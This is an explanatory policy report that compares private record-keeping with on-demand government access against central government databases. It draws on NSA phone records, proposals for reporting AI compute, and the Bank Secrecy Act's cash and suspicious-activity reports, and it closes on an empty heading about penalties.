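# Private record-keeping with government access on demand, compared with central government databases

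## Two ways to keep records that governments want to consult

In the ordinary course of business, private firms make records that governments want to consult. A bank records every transfer, a phone company records calls for billing, and an airline keeps a file on every booking. Investigators value these records largely because they cover the time before an investigation began. When someone becomes a suspect, the phone company may still have a record of whom they called last year. Officials have recently also taken an interest in records of who uses very large amounts of computing power to build artificial intelligence (AI).

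Records that a government wants to consult can stay with private firms or go into a central government database. Under private retention, firms keep the records on their own systems, either because the law requires it or out of habit, and the government holds no copy by default. An official who needs a particular record gets access on demand, through a request, subpoena, court order or warrant. Under a central database, a public agency receives records on everyone the scheme covers and can search them without going back to the firm.

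The British government considered creating a single government database of who contacted whom by phone, email and web, when, and for how long. In April 2009 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, ruled it out and proposed that phone and internet companies store the records instead, according to JURIST's *UK home secretary rules out central database for communications records* (2009). She did so on privacy grounds, though the government still called the database the "most effective" solution, as the legal news service Out-Law reported in *Government drops plans for single communications database over privacy concerns*. Estimates of the database's cost ran into billions of pounds.

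### Who creates, stores, sends and searches

People debating these systems tend to conflate four questions: who creates a record, who stores it, what moves to the government and when, and who may search it. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Firms create most of these records, usually for their own purposes but sometimes only because a law requires it. The custodian is whoever stores the records and is responsible for their security. This is normally the firm or a public agency, but it could be another body that holds records for both. The firm might hand over records only when an official asks, send a report when some condition is met, or send all its records.

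An agency can hold a complete set of records and still lack permission to search them, a distinction that is especially easy to miss. From March to September 2009, the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept its database of Americans' phone records but generally needed a judge's approval for each search, according to *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013). That report came from the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, which President Obama convened after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents. The reverse also happens, when a firm is the only holder of the records but gives officials whatever they ask for.

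Bulk collection means that the government takes in whole sets of records without first naming a person, an account or a device, but the boundary is imprecise. A US presidential directive of 2014 defined collection as bulk if the agency did not use a "discriminant", such as a search term. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) objects that "Syria" would then count as a discriminant, and collection on a vast number of people would count as targeted. It prefers to call collection bulk if a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets, but admits that "significant" is imprecise too. Under either definition, a law that makes phone companies keep every customer's call records is not itself bulk collection, because the government has not collected anything yet, although the law may cover just as many people.

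### Four designs

The answers to these questions usually combine in one of four ways.

1. Firms keep the records and answer requests. A US regulation makes phone companies hold the billing records of toll calls for 18 months, and investigators ask for the ones they need.
2. Firms keep the records and also file triggered reports, which they must send to an agency when a customer passes a set amount, when they suspect something, or when a request names a subject. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, for example, US banks report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day.
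3. Firms send everything, continuously or on a fixed schedule. The NSA's phone database worked like this, with a few phone companies handing over their call records wholesale.
4. The person or company concerned files directly with the agency, and no firm stands in between. A US rule that took effect in January 2024 told companies to report their ultimate owners to the Treasury, which has since cut the duty back.

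Most real systems combine the two. A US bank keeps the full history of an account and answers subpoenas about it, but it also files reports when certain activity triggers them. Those reports accumulate in a Treasury database that officials can search. This database is a partial central store, containing the reported activity but not most of what customers do with their money.

Proposals for AI computing also mix the two approaches. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats keeping records and reporting them as separate duties. Cloud companies would often hold information until an official produces legal authority for it, but would report to the government in cases such as a very large training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) goes further and proposes that cloud companies send each customer's total computing use to the US Commerce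 Department, or to accredited auditors, twice a year. This resembles a central database because it covers every customer on a schedule, but the companies would mostly send totals with supporting records and keep the detailed logs themselves.

### Breach exposure, oversight and cost

Breach exposure is one of three useful measures for comparing these designs. It has two parts that are best considered separately, the likelihood that someone steals or leaks the records and the harm that one theft does. If ten firms each hold a tenth of the records, and each runs an independent 1% risk of a total theft in a given year, the chance that at least one of them suffers a theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Each theft takes a tenth of the records. A central agency with the same 1% risk would lose all the records in one theft. The average loss is 1% of the records a year under both designs, but thefts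 from the firms are smaller and more frequent.

The sum doesn't account for differences in how well custodians guard records, or for the fact that combined records are often worth more to a thief than separate ones. The President's Review Group described a "nightmare scenario" in which an outsider breaks into a mass government database and makes all of it public. Private records can be breached too. Heim and colleagues, who want cloud companies to keep more records, accept that attackers sometimes succeed against these companies despite their heavy spending on security. A firm that needs its records for billing will keep them whatever the government does, so a central database often gives attackers a second target.

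Oversight concerns who sees a search, who approves it and who can contest it. When a firm holds the records, it knows about each government request, can count the requests and can sometimes challenge them in court. When an agency searches the government's own database, no outside firm is involved, so the agency has to build in another check. The National Research Council committee described how to do this by sealing off the data, allowing queries only through a "guard" program that enforces the rules, and recording every query in a log that nobody can alter. Someone must still read the log, and the committee noted that outsiders had to rely on the NSA's assurance that it audited its searches properly, because the queries were usually secret.

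The remaining criterion is cost, including who pays. Private retention can look cheap because its costs do not appear in a public budget. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives figures for American efforts against financial crime that illustrate this. The 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for the Treasury bureau in charge, while one estimate put the compliance costs of US financial institutions at $40.7 billion in 2022, nearly 180 times as much. The industry figure covers much more than storing records, so it indicates where to look for costs but does not estimate the cost of retention itself. Governments can also cover part of the cost. The President's Review Group thought that if Congress made phone companies hold call records for longer, the government should reimburse them.

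### Why anyone wants records of computing

"Compute" is shorthand for computing power and the hardware that supplies it. A compute provider is a firm that rents out compute, such as a cloud company with large clusters of AI chips. A compute record is data on who used how much compute, on which chips, when and where.

Governments care about these records because training, the stage at which an AI model learns from data, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic for the largest models. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A count of FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. Providers can work out the size of a customer's job with a formula that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* takes from Heim and colleagues:

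compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the format usual for training. If utilization, the fraction of that peak speed the chips actually reached, was a third, then 95 days of training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 25 times as much. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

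Few people can do this without the chips' owner noticing. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have most of the numbers in the formula without looking at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim also expected the great majority of customers to use far less computing power than a frontier model needs, and the few others to use about that much or more. If they are right, a threshold would pick out those few without catching many others. A government could then use the records to see which companies are working at the frontier, and to help trace who was responsible after an accident or an attack.

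There are also few custodians. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies like these. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory instead use chips their parent companies own. Heim and colleagues count a firm as a compute provider even if its only customer is itself, because a developer could otherwise escape the rules by calling its use internal.

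Chip use is an imperfect guide to what someone is building. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that most of the company's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably tell training from running a finished model, but could not verify what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and data. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), someone misusing a finished model probably would not use enough compute to stand out.

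Export controls give governments another reason to consult data center records. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence to export advanced chips if the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Applying such a rule requires knowing who a data center's customers are and how much compute they use.

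### The case for each side

The best argument for private retention is that it puts a second party between the state and the data. Rozenshtein (2018) argues in *Surveillance Intermediaries* that large technology companies constrain government surveillance because the government depends on their cooperation. His leading example is Apple, which in 2016 challenged a court order to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. If the government had already held the data, it would not have needed Apple's cooperation. The President's Review Group reached a similar view from the government's side. It had found no official efforts to suppress dissent, but it worried that an analyst might look someone up out of spite, or that later senior officials might find a vast store of private information too tempting to leave alone.

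How much protection a private record-keeper gives depends on the firm. Firms can make government access easy as well as hard, as *Developments in the Law* (2018) points out in the *Harvard Law Review*. Avidan Cover, whom Yan Fang cites in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that service providers cannot act as a check on government at all, because they have an interest in cooperating with it. AI raises a further problem, because a developer using its own chips would keep the records about itself.

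The main argument for a central database is that it allows records to be matched across firms. Suppose a rule applies to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer splits a run across three cloud companies, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. Each company sees only an amount below the threshold, and only someone with all three sets of records can work out that the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. The companies might pool their records, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict this. Phone records raise the same difficulty, because investigators want to follow chains of calls between customers of different companies. The President's Review Group conceded that searching many private databases quickly could be a problem.

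A central database also makes one body responsible for the records. That body has one set of security standards to meet and one log to audit, and it can keep old records that a firm would have deleted. Old records matter when investigators need to look into the past of someone they have only just identified, and the National Research Council committee concluded that no software can fully replace bulk collection for this purpose. R&D World reported that the committee also said data held by communications companies might be a partial substitute in some circumstances. Whether it is depends on how long the companies keep the data.

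The President's Review Group suggested a fallback that combines private record-keeping with a central database. If searching company by company proved so slow that it seriously undermined a program of substantial value, Congress could authorize a private organization to hold all the phone records, and the NSA would send its queries there. This would let the NSA match records across companies again while keeping the records out of government hands. But because the records would all be in one place, a thief who broke in could steal as many as from a government database.

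## Bank records under the Bank Secrecy Act

Since 1970, the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) has limited secrecy by requiring American financial institutions to keep records and file reports that help government agencies catch money laundering, the practice of making criminal proceeds look legitimate. Congress passed it as the Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act. The Supreme Court rejected the main constitutional challenges to it in the 1970s.

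Congress has expanded the Act several times since. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required banks to verify the identity of new customers and search their records for suspects named by the government. It also let banks share information about suspected launderers with one another. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required companies to report their owners to the government. It also required the Justice Department to account for how it used the reports the Act already required, to help establish whether they were useful. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau created in 1990 that administers the Bank Secrecy Act.

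### From account opening to a federal search

Suppose a restaurant owner opens an account for her company. The bank takes her name, date of birth, address and an identification number to check who she is. Because the customer is a company, the bank must also identify one person who manages it and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. The bank asks what the account is for and gives it a risk rating that determines how closely to watch it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes these rules in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). At the banks GAO visited, this work took about half an hour for a personal account and more than an hour for a business one.

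A bank must keep identifying details of any funds transfer of $3,000 or more, and it must generally keep records for five years. For details of a customer's identity, the five years start when the account closes, so if a customer keeps an account for 20 years, the bank holds those details for 25 years.

The bank keeps all of this on its own systems, and federal banking agencies send examiners to check that it is complying. In each fiscal year from 2015 to 2018, they cited BSA violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised. Few of these violations involved weaknesses in a bank's compliance program as a whole, though such failures can be very expensive, as they were for TD Bank in 2024.

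The bank also reports some of the restaurant owner's activity to FinCEN. If she deposits $12,000 in cash, the bank files a currency transaction report (CTR). If it suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which it must keep secret from her.

If a bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) about a customer, a tax investigator can find it two years later by searching for her name in BSA Search, FinCEN's online tool. The SAR shows where she banks and what worried the bank. Banks must hand over the documents behind a SAR when a law enforcement agency asks, even without a subpoena. Getting the rest of her account history normally takes a subpoena or some other legal order.

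The report has worked as an index to records still held at the bank. Law enforcement officials told GAO that without it, an investigator might need informants or surveillance just to learn which bank a suspect uses. A subpoena to that bank might then reveal accounts at other banks, each needing another subpoena. An official at one agency said this could take weeks or months. Investigators can also find the right bank through FinCEN, which can send banks the names of suspected terrorists and money launderers and require them to report any matches within 14 days.

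### A central database and its copies

About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. In that year, 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to BSA Search, up from 432 in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. Users ran more than 63.9 million searches across all systems.

Only 2.52 million of those searches went through FinCEN's own tool. The other 61.38 million, or 96%, came from federal agencies with what FinCEN calls "integrated access", meaning they load the reports into their own computer systems. According to the Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2023), most of these agencies downloaded an encrypted file every day containing everything FinCEN had received that day. Eleven agencies had such access, with about 35,000 users in total, compared with about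 14,000 users of FinCEN's own tool.

The 63.9 million searches probably include a great deal of automated matching, so the total is a poor guide to how many people investigators looked up. FBI officials told GAO that their system electronically searches every BSA report, and that each month it looks for new reports relevant to open cases and emails them to the agents.

In this hybrid system, the government may keep the reports it receives longer than banks keep their own records. FinCEN officials told Treasury OIG that they kept all reports indefinitely, though they were looking into archiving those more than 11 years old. A bank only has to keep its copy of a report for five years after filing it.

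### What the reports contribute to investigations

Much of the recent evidence comes from the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7% of the investigations the division opened in fiscal 2025 began with a BSA filing. In 88.6% of all investigations opened that year, the main subject had at least one BSA filing.

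The 11.7% are cases that started because a bank or another business reported something. Access on demand could not easily have produced these leads, because an investigator without a suspect has nobody to ask the bank about. Teams of investigators in all 94 federal court districts meet regularly to look for leads in new reports.

The 88.6% figure measures how often investigators could find a report on someone they were investigating, whatever had first drawn their attention, but not whether the report helped. Someone with a busy cash business will have CTRs whether or not they cheat on their taxes, and the main subject had at least one in 66.8% of the new investigations. Interpreting that percentage requires the equivalent figure for similar taxpayers whom the IRS did not investigate, which the IRS metrics don't include. The metrics give a 98% conviction rate for cases in which the main subject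 had a filing, but no rate for cases without one.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) have led to many more investigations than currency transaction reports (CTRs), which cover large cash payments. Of the investigations that began with a filing, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, and CTRs started only about 1% of all the division's new investigations. Yet financial institutions file more than four CTRs for every SAR. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) likewise found that law enforcement used only a small portion of the CTRs on file. The IRS still values CTRs because they record exact transactions, which investigators can use as evidence even in cases that began another way.

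Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is much more critical. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* compares the number of reports filed in fiscal 2025 with his estimate of how many IRS investigations they started. He argues that the Act rests on the idea that crime would go unnoticed if banks did not report it. If the reports mostly help after investigators already suspect someone, he says, there is no reason to make banks file them, and investigators should get a warrant for the records they need.

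Anthony's count of 275 IRS investigations that began with a filing is too low. He estimates that the IRS division conducted 2,631 investigations in 2025, based on the average for earlier years. If 11.7% of those began with a filing, the count should be about 308. His figure includes only the cases that began with a SAR (2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275). His comparison is also unfair, because it sets reports that hundreds of agencies can use against the cases of a single agency. He then generously assumes that the reports prompted all 5,957 of the FBI arrests that FinCEN linked to them, and calculates a "success rate" of 0.02%. But nobody expects most CTRs to lead to an arrest, since banks have to file them on innocent customers too.

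The argument for warrants still holds despite these corrections, because it depends on what the reports are for, not the exact count. The agencies had already made their case in February 2026, three months before Anthony wrote. "BSA data is often the first signal that something isn't right," said Guy Ficco, the head of the division, in an IRS (2026) statement. "Often" is hard to reconcile with the 11.7% figure, but his description of the filings as pieces of a puzzle that help investigators follow money and build cases is more defensible.

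The best support for that claim is a GAO survey of 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, about 57% of whom replied. GAO estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used BSA reports in them. At least 74% of the people who used the reports said that they had no other source for the same information, or only a less efficient one. This figure combines the two answers, so we can't tell from it how many cases would have failed if investigators had needed a warrant each time and how many would only have taken longer. Anthony accepts that searching without warrants makes investigators' work easier, but objects that the Constitution exists to limit government power, even when the limits are inconvenient.

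Better data could narrow the dispute, but the agencies have mostly not gathered it. In 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal, GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used the reports or whether the reports affected case outcomes. Some of this is hard to record because SARs are confidential, so a prosecutor may receive a suspect's account details without learning that a SAR led to them. FinCEN surveys its users instead. In fiscal 2025, 91% of respondents found the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

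### What compliance costs banks

GAO estimated compliance costs by visiting 11 banks and credit unions in 2019. For each one, it calculated the cost of the staff time spent on every requirement the year before, then added payments to outside firms and for specialized software. The totals ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. Larger banks spent more, but compliance took up about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. However, one large credit union spent 4.9%, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*.

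The breakdown of these costs matters for any plan to make firms keep records:

| Requirement | Average share of direct compliance costs |
|---|---|
| Identifying customers and assessing their risk | 29% |
| Deciding what to report and filing it | 28% |
| Internal controls, testing and training | 18% |
| Software and general outside contractors | 17% |
| Everything else, including records of wire transfers | about 8% |

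At the 11 banks GAO studied, keeping records of wire transfers accounted for less than 5% of the total cost of complying with the Act, on average. Finding out who customers were and deciding which transactions to report cost much more. GAO somewhat understated the cost of storage because it left out indirect costs such as office space and the depreciation of computers. The sample was also too small to represent the whole industry.

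Estimates for the whole industry are much larger and harder to check. Anthony puts the cost at $59 billion a year, citing a 2023 LexisNexis study of financial crime compliance, but doesn't explain how the study arrived at that figure. About 2,800 banks would have to spend $21 million each to reach that total. This suggests that the study included substantial costs that GAO left out. It doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because the country's biggest banks surely spend far more than any in GAO's sample, and many of the filers are not banks. Neither this figure nor the $40.7 billion that Egan and Heim cite is a reliable estimate of the cost of keeping records.

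Customers bear some of the burden of compliance in ways that don't appear in banks' compliance budgets. Most of the banks in GAO's sample charged no fee to recover their compliance costs, but they restricted riskier products and services to keep those costs down.

### Who checks the searches

FinCEN's database is protected mainly by limits on who can search it, and no judge approves individual searches. To get access, an agency applies to FinCEN, explains why it needs the data and signs an agreement. A coordinator at the agency then chooses the individual users, who must take training every two years. FinCEN turned down about 39% of the 103 law enforcement applications it received from 2015 to 2018. Each year it also inspects agencies that have access to its search tool, and it monitors searches for irregular use.

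Restricting access also limits how much local police can use the reports. In 2018 fewer than 1% of local law enforcement agencies could search the database directly, and GAO urged FinCEN to help the others make more use of the reports. Agencies without direct access can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to run a search, but coordinators told GAO that they require a case number, so a local detective cannot use this route to look for new leads.

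Treasury's inspector general audits FinCEN and has published three of four planned reports. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2024) tested 104 active accounts at outside agencies. All of the users' agencies had signed agreements, and everyone who had recently searched the database had done the training. But agencies were also supposed to tell FinCEN when they cut off a user for improper searches, and FinCEN had no documents showing that any had done so. Its staff said the rule was hard to enforce. FinCEN was also slow to close the accounts of its own departing employees at least six times, once taking 24 days, as the trade publication moneylaundering.com reported in *Inspector General Criticizes FinCEN*.

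The copies held by other agencies were even harder to supervise. FinCEN relied entirely on the 11 agencies to manage their roughly 35,000 users and had no list of them, according to Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). Its policy was to reconsider at least every five years whether each agency still needed a copy, but the auditors found no evidence that it had done so. One bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had access for more than ten years without a written agreement, until FinCEN ended that access in 2022. One FinCEN record listed 13 agencies with copies and another listed 14, but the true number was 11.

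Copies also make mistakes harder to correct. FinCEN sometimes hides a report from searches because it is inaccurate, duplicated or too sensitive, and the agencies with copies are then supposed to delete theirs. Treasury OIG found that FinCEN had not made sure they all did. An official at another agency told the auditors that delays in hiding a report could expose an undercover agent.

FinCEN accepted all the recommendations in the 2026 audit. It said it had renewed more than 70% of its agreements with agencies and would reassess the need for each copy every five years, though the auditors had not yet checked these claims. Much of what they criticized dates from 2019, and FinCEN has improved in at least one respect since then. It now reports the total number of searches agencies run on their own copies, which it did not track when GAO published its study in 2020.

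None of these audits shows how often people search the database improperly. FinCEN employees once accused another Treasury office of systematically spying on Americans' financial records, but an audit found that the office had not repeatedly broken surveillance laws, according to BuzzFeed News. Leaks are better documented, since journalists based the FinCEN Files investigation on leaked SARs. The inspector general's fourth report, which had not been published when the third appeared in February 2026, will cover how FinCEN monitors the use of its data.

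## What makes a bank report: amounts, suspicion and requests

Banks keep far more records than they report, so the size of FinCEN's database depends on what triggers a report. The trigger can be a large amount of cash, a suspicion, or a request that names a customer.

### More than $10,000 in cash

The $10,000 threshold for a currency transaction report (CTR) applies to the total cash that one person pays in or takes out in a business day, including cash that someone else handles on that person's behalf. The bank has 15 days to file. It doesn't have to decide whether the customer is doing anything wrong, so the rule is easy for banks to follow and for examiners to check. FinCEN received 21.5 million CTRs in fiscal 2025, up from 20.6 million in fiscal 2022.

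The $10,000 threshold dates from the 1970s, when that sum would buy two Corvettes, as Anthony points out. Inflation has since extended the rule to much smaller sums in real terms, though nobody decided that it should. In June 2026, two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained to FinCEN that its old thresholds produce tens of millions of unused reports. They cited a GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of CTRs. That figure presumably leaves out automated matching, since FBI software searches every report, but it suggests that investigators seldom open one.

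A House bill would raise the threshold to $30,000 and index it to inflation. The committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. The sponsor's office said in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) that the bill would cut banks' compliance burden by 60% to 80%. That is hard to believe for compliance as a whole, because deciding what to report and filing it made up only 28% of direct compliance costs at the banks GAO studied.

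The Treasury may act without Congress. FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that senior officials might raise the thresholds, as Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said new thresholds might depend on how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

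FinCEN has ordered a lower threshold for some firms near the Mexican border. Until March 2027, money services businesses, such as check cashers, in parts of Texas and New Mexico must also report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that FinCEN narrowed the order in September from whole counties to particular zip codes.

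### Splitting cash to avoid a report

Because the reporting threshold is published, people can stay under it. Someone with $27,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 at each of three banks, and none of the banks would have to file a CTR. This is called structuring, and it is a crime in itself. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) sets out the legal definition, which covers cash transactions of any amount, at any number of banks and over any number of days, if their purpose is to avoid a CTR. The definition applies wherever the money came from, so it covers legally earned cash too. Without this ban, anyone could legally avoid the reports by splitting up their transactions.

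Whether transactions count as structuring depends on the customer's purpose, which banks have to guess. A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if at least $5,000 is involved. But under FinCEN's guidance, transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require one. If a restaurant usually takes in $9,500 over a weekend, its owner can deposit that much every Monday without the bank having to report her.

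In the three-bank example, each bank sees only one $9,000 deposit. Banks are allowed to share information with each other in such cases, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so. Filers mentioned this kind of sharing in about 65,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or 1.4% of the total.

### Suspicion

Regulators introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996 because launderers had learned to work around fixed rules. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Előd Takáts, 2006) explains that regulators left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not be sure what would trigger a report.

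A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on activity involving $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime. It has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts behind the suspicion, or up to 60 if it needs time to identify a suspect. A bill in the U.S. Senate would raise the threshold to $10,000.

The secrecy rule for SARs also forbids banks to reveal anything that would show that a report exists. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) gives the reasons: disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. The bank can still ask where the money came from, or say that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, even if the customer could then guess that there is a report. But because nobody is allowed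 to confirm that a report exists, the customer can hardly dispute it.

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. A few banks file a large share of them. Butler (2026) writes in *More SARs, not better ones* that the largest institutions file more than 500 a day, about as many as the average community bank files in ten years.

### Why most alerts are false

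Banks use software to flag transactions for their staff to review. Because money laundering is rare, even fairly accurate software will flag mostly legitimate transactions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank handles a million transactions, of which 1,000 are laundering, and that its software correctly classifies 95% of the laundering and 95% of the legitimate transactions. It would flag 950 laundering transactions and 49,950 legitimate ones.

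| | Laundering | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software catches 950 of the 1,000 cases of laundering, yet only 1.9% of the flagged transactions, or about one in 54, are laundering. In general, if a share *a* of transactions is laundering and the software is right with probability *d*, the share of flagged transactions that are laundering is:

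*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*))

Human review can greatly improve on this. If staff also judged 95% of cases correctly, and their mistakes were independent of the software's, they would pass on about 3,400 of the flagged transactions, and 27% of those would be laundering. Real reviewers probably do less well, because they work from much of the same data as the software. The law also gives them a reason to report doubtful cases.

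### When heavier fines make reports less useful

Takáts built a mathematical model of this decision. In the model, the bank gets an imperfect signal about each transaction, much like the flag in the table, and decides whether to report it. A report is too short to convey everything the bank knows, so the government has to go by whether the bank filed one. It fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, but it never fines the bank for reporting a legitimate one. A bank that wants to save money will therefore report even an unflagged transaction if:

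chance it is laundering × chance the government finds out × fine > cost of filing

In the table, about one in 19,000 unflagged transactions is laundering. Suppose the government would uncover a tenth of those cases, and a report costs $50 to file. Once the fine exceeds about $9.5 million, the bank saves money by reporting every transaction. The government then receives a million reports, and one in 1,000 of them concerns laundering. That is the same proportion as among all transactions, so the reports no longer help the government choose whom to investigate, a problem Takáts calls "crying wolf".

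Very low fines don't work either, because the bank then has no reason to monitor its customers. In the model, the government catches equally few launderers with very low and very high fines, but very high fines waste more money because the bank still pays to monitor and report. Takáts recommends moderate fines, perhaps with a fee for each report so that false alarms cost the bank money.

The model also suggests that cheaper reporting could be a problem, because a smaller fine would then be enough to make a bank report everything. That fine is proportional to the cost of filing, so if software cut the cost to $25, the fine in the example would fall to about $4.7 million. Butler expects AI agents that screen and write up cases to cause a surge in SARs over the next two to four years.

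Banks do face the lopsided penalties that Takáts assumed. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, told Butler that nobody had ever got into trouble for filing too much. Takáts found that fines and reports had both risen in the United States over the previous decade, while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This fits the model, but prosecutions might also have fallen because prosecutors turned to other crimes.

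*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found contrary evidence in Italy, using confidential supervisory data to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which banks need some pressure to look for laundering at all. It is unclear whether American banks are already past the point where more pressure does harm.

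The House committee leaders' letter implies that few SARs are useful, since it says that 4% lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. But that figure comes from a 2018 report by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. It is also a poor measure of how many SARs are useful, because investigators can read one in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

### Easing the pressure to file

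In October 2025, FinCEN issued guidance that removed some of the paperwork around SARs. It told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to file. They also don't have to carry out a separate review of every customer they have reported, as long as their ordinary monitoring would pick up further suspicious activity. Banks had mistakenly come to believe that these reviews were required after FinCEN suggested in 2000 that they report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days.

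This should reduce defensive filing a little, because filing can be the easier choice when a bank has to justify in writing every report it doesn't file. But the guidance left the law and the fines unchanged, and JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* predicts that many banks may keep documenting their decisions not to file.

A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would go further. According to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, regulators would generally take enforcement action against a bank that had set up a sound compliance program only for a "significant or systemic failure" in running it. In Takáts's terms, this would lower the expected fine for a single missed report. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule for the banks it supervises. Neither rule would change the dollar thresholds,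 and Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals in late October.

In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also withdrew a plan to make banks keep more records, as EconoTimes reported in *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The plan would have lowered the threshold for keeping details of funds transfers from $3,000 to $250 for some transfers across the US border.

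### Requests about named people

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets FinCEN ask financial institutions to search their records for a named suspect. The investigator who initiates the request must have credible evidence that the person is involved in terrorism or money laundering.

In fiscal 2025, 114 law enforcement agencies made 1,065 of these requests, all but 58 of them about money laundering. The requests named 6,883 subjects and went to 13,887 institutions, which sent back 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each subject. If every institution looked for every subject, they made about 96 million checks, and roughly one in 1,500 produced a match. The institutions reported only the matches, so the government received no information about their other customers.

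But with each request, the government tells thousands of firms that it suspects someone who may be innocent. A match shows only that a bank has an account or transaction that appears to belong to that person.

### How much data each lead takes

Requests probably give the government the least data for each useful lead, because every response concerns someone already under suspicion. There is little evidence for this, since FinCEN publishes the number of responses but not how many helped. Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's 2025 awards, and 14 of those had used section 314(a), but the agencies chose these cases to show the value of bank reports.

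Only CTRs and SARs can point to a suspect nobody has thought of. In the IRS figures for fiscal 2025, a SAR was about 43 times as likely as a CTR to start a criminal investigation. The comparison covers a single agency and ignores the use of CTRs as evidence in cases that began some other way. Still, it suggests that investigators would miss far fewer new cases if they lost a million random CTRs than if they lost a million random SARs.

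## Penalties for failing to keep records or report: TD Bank, Binance and Danske Bank

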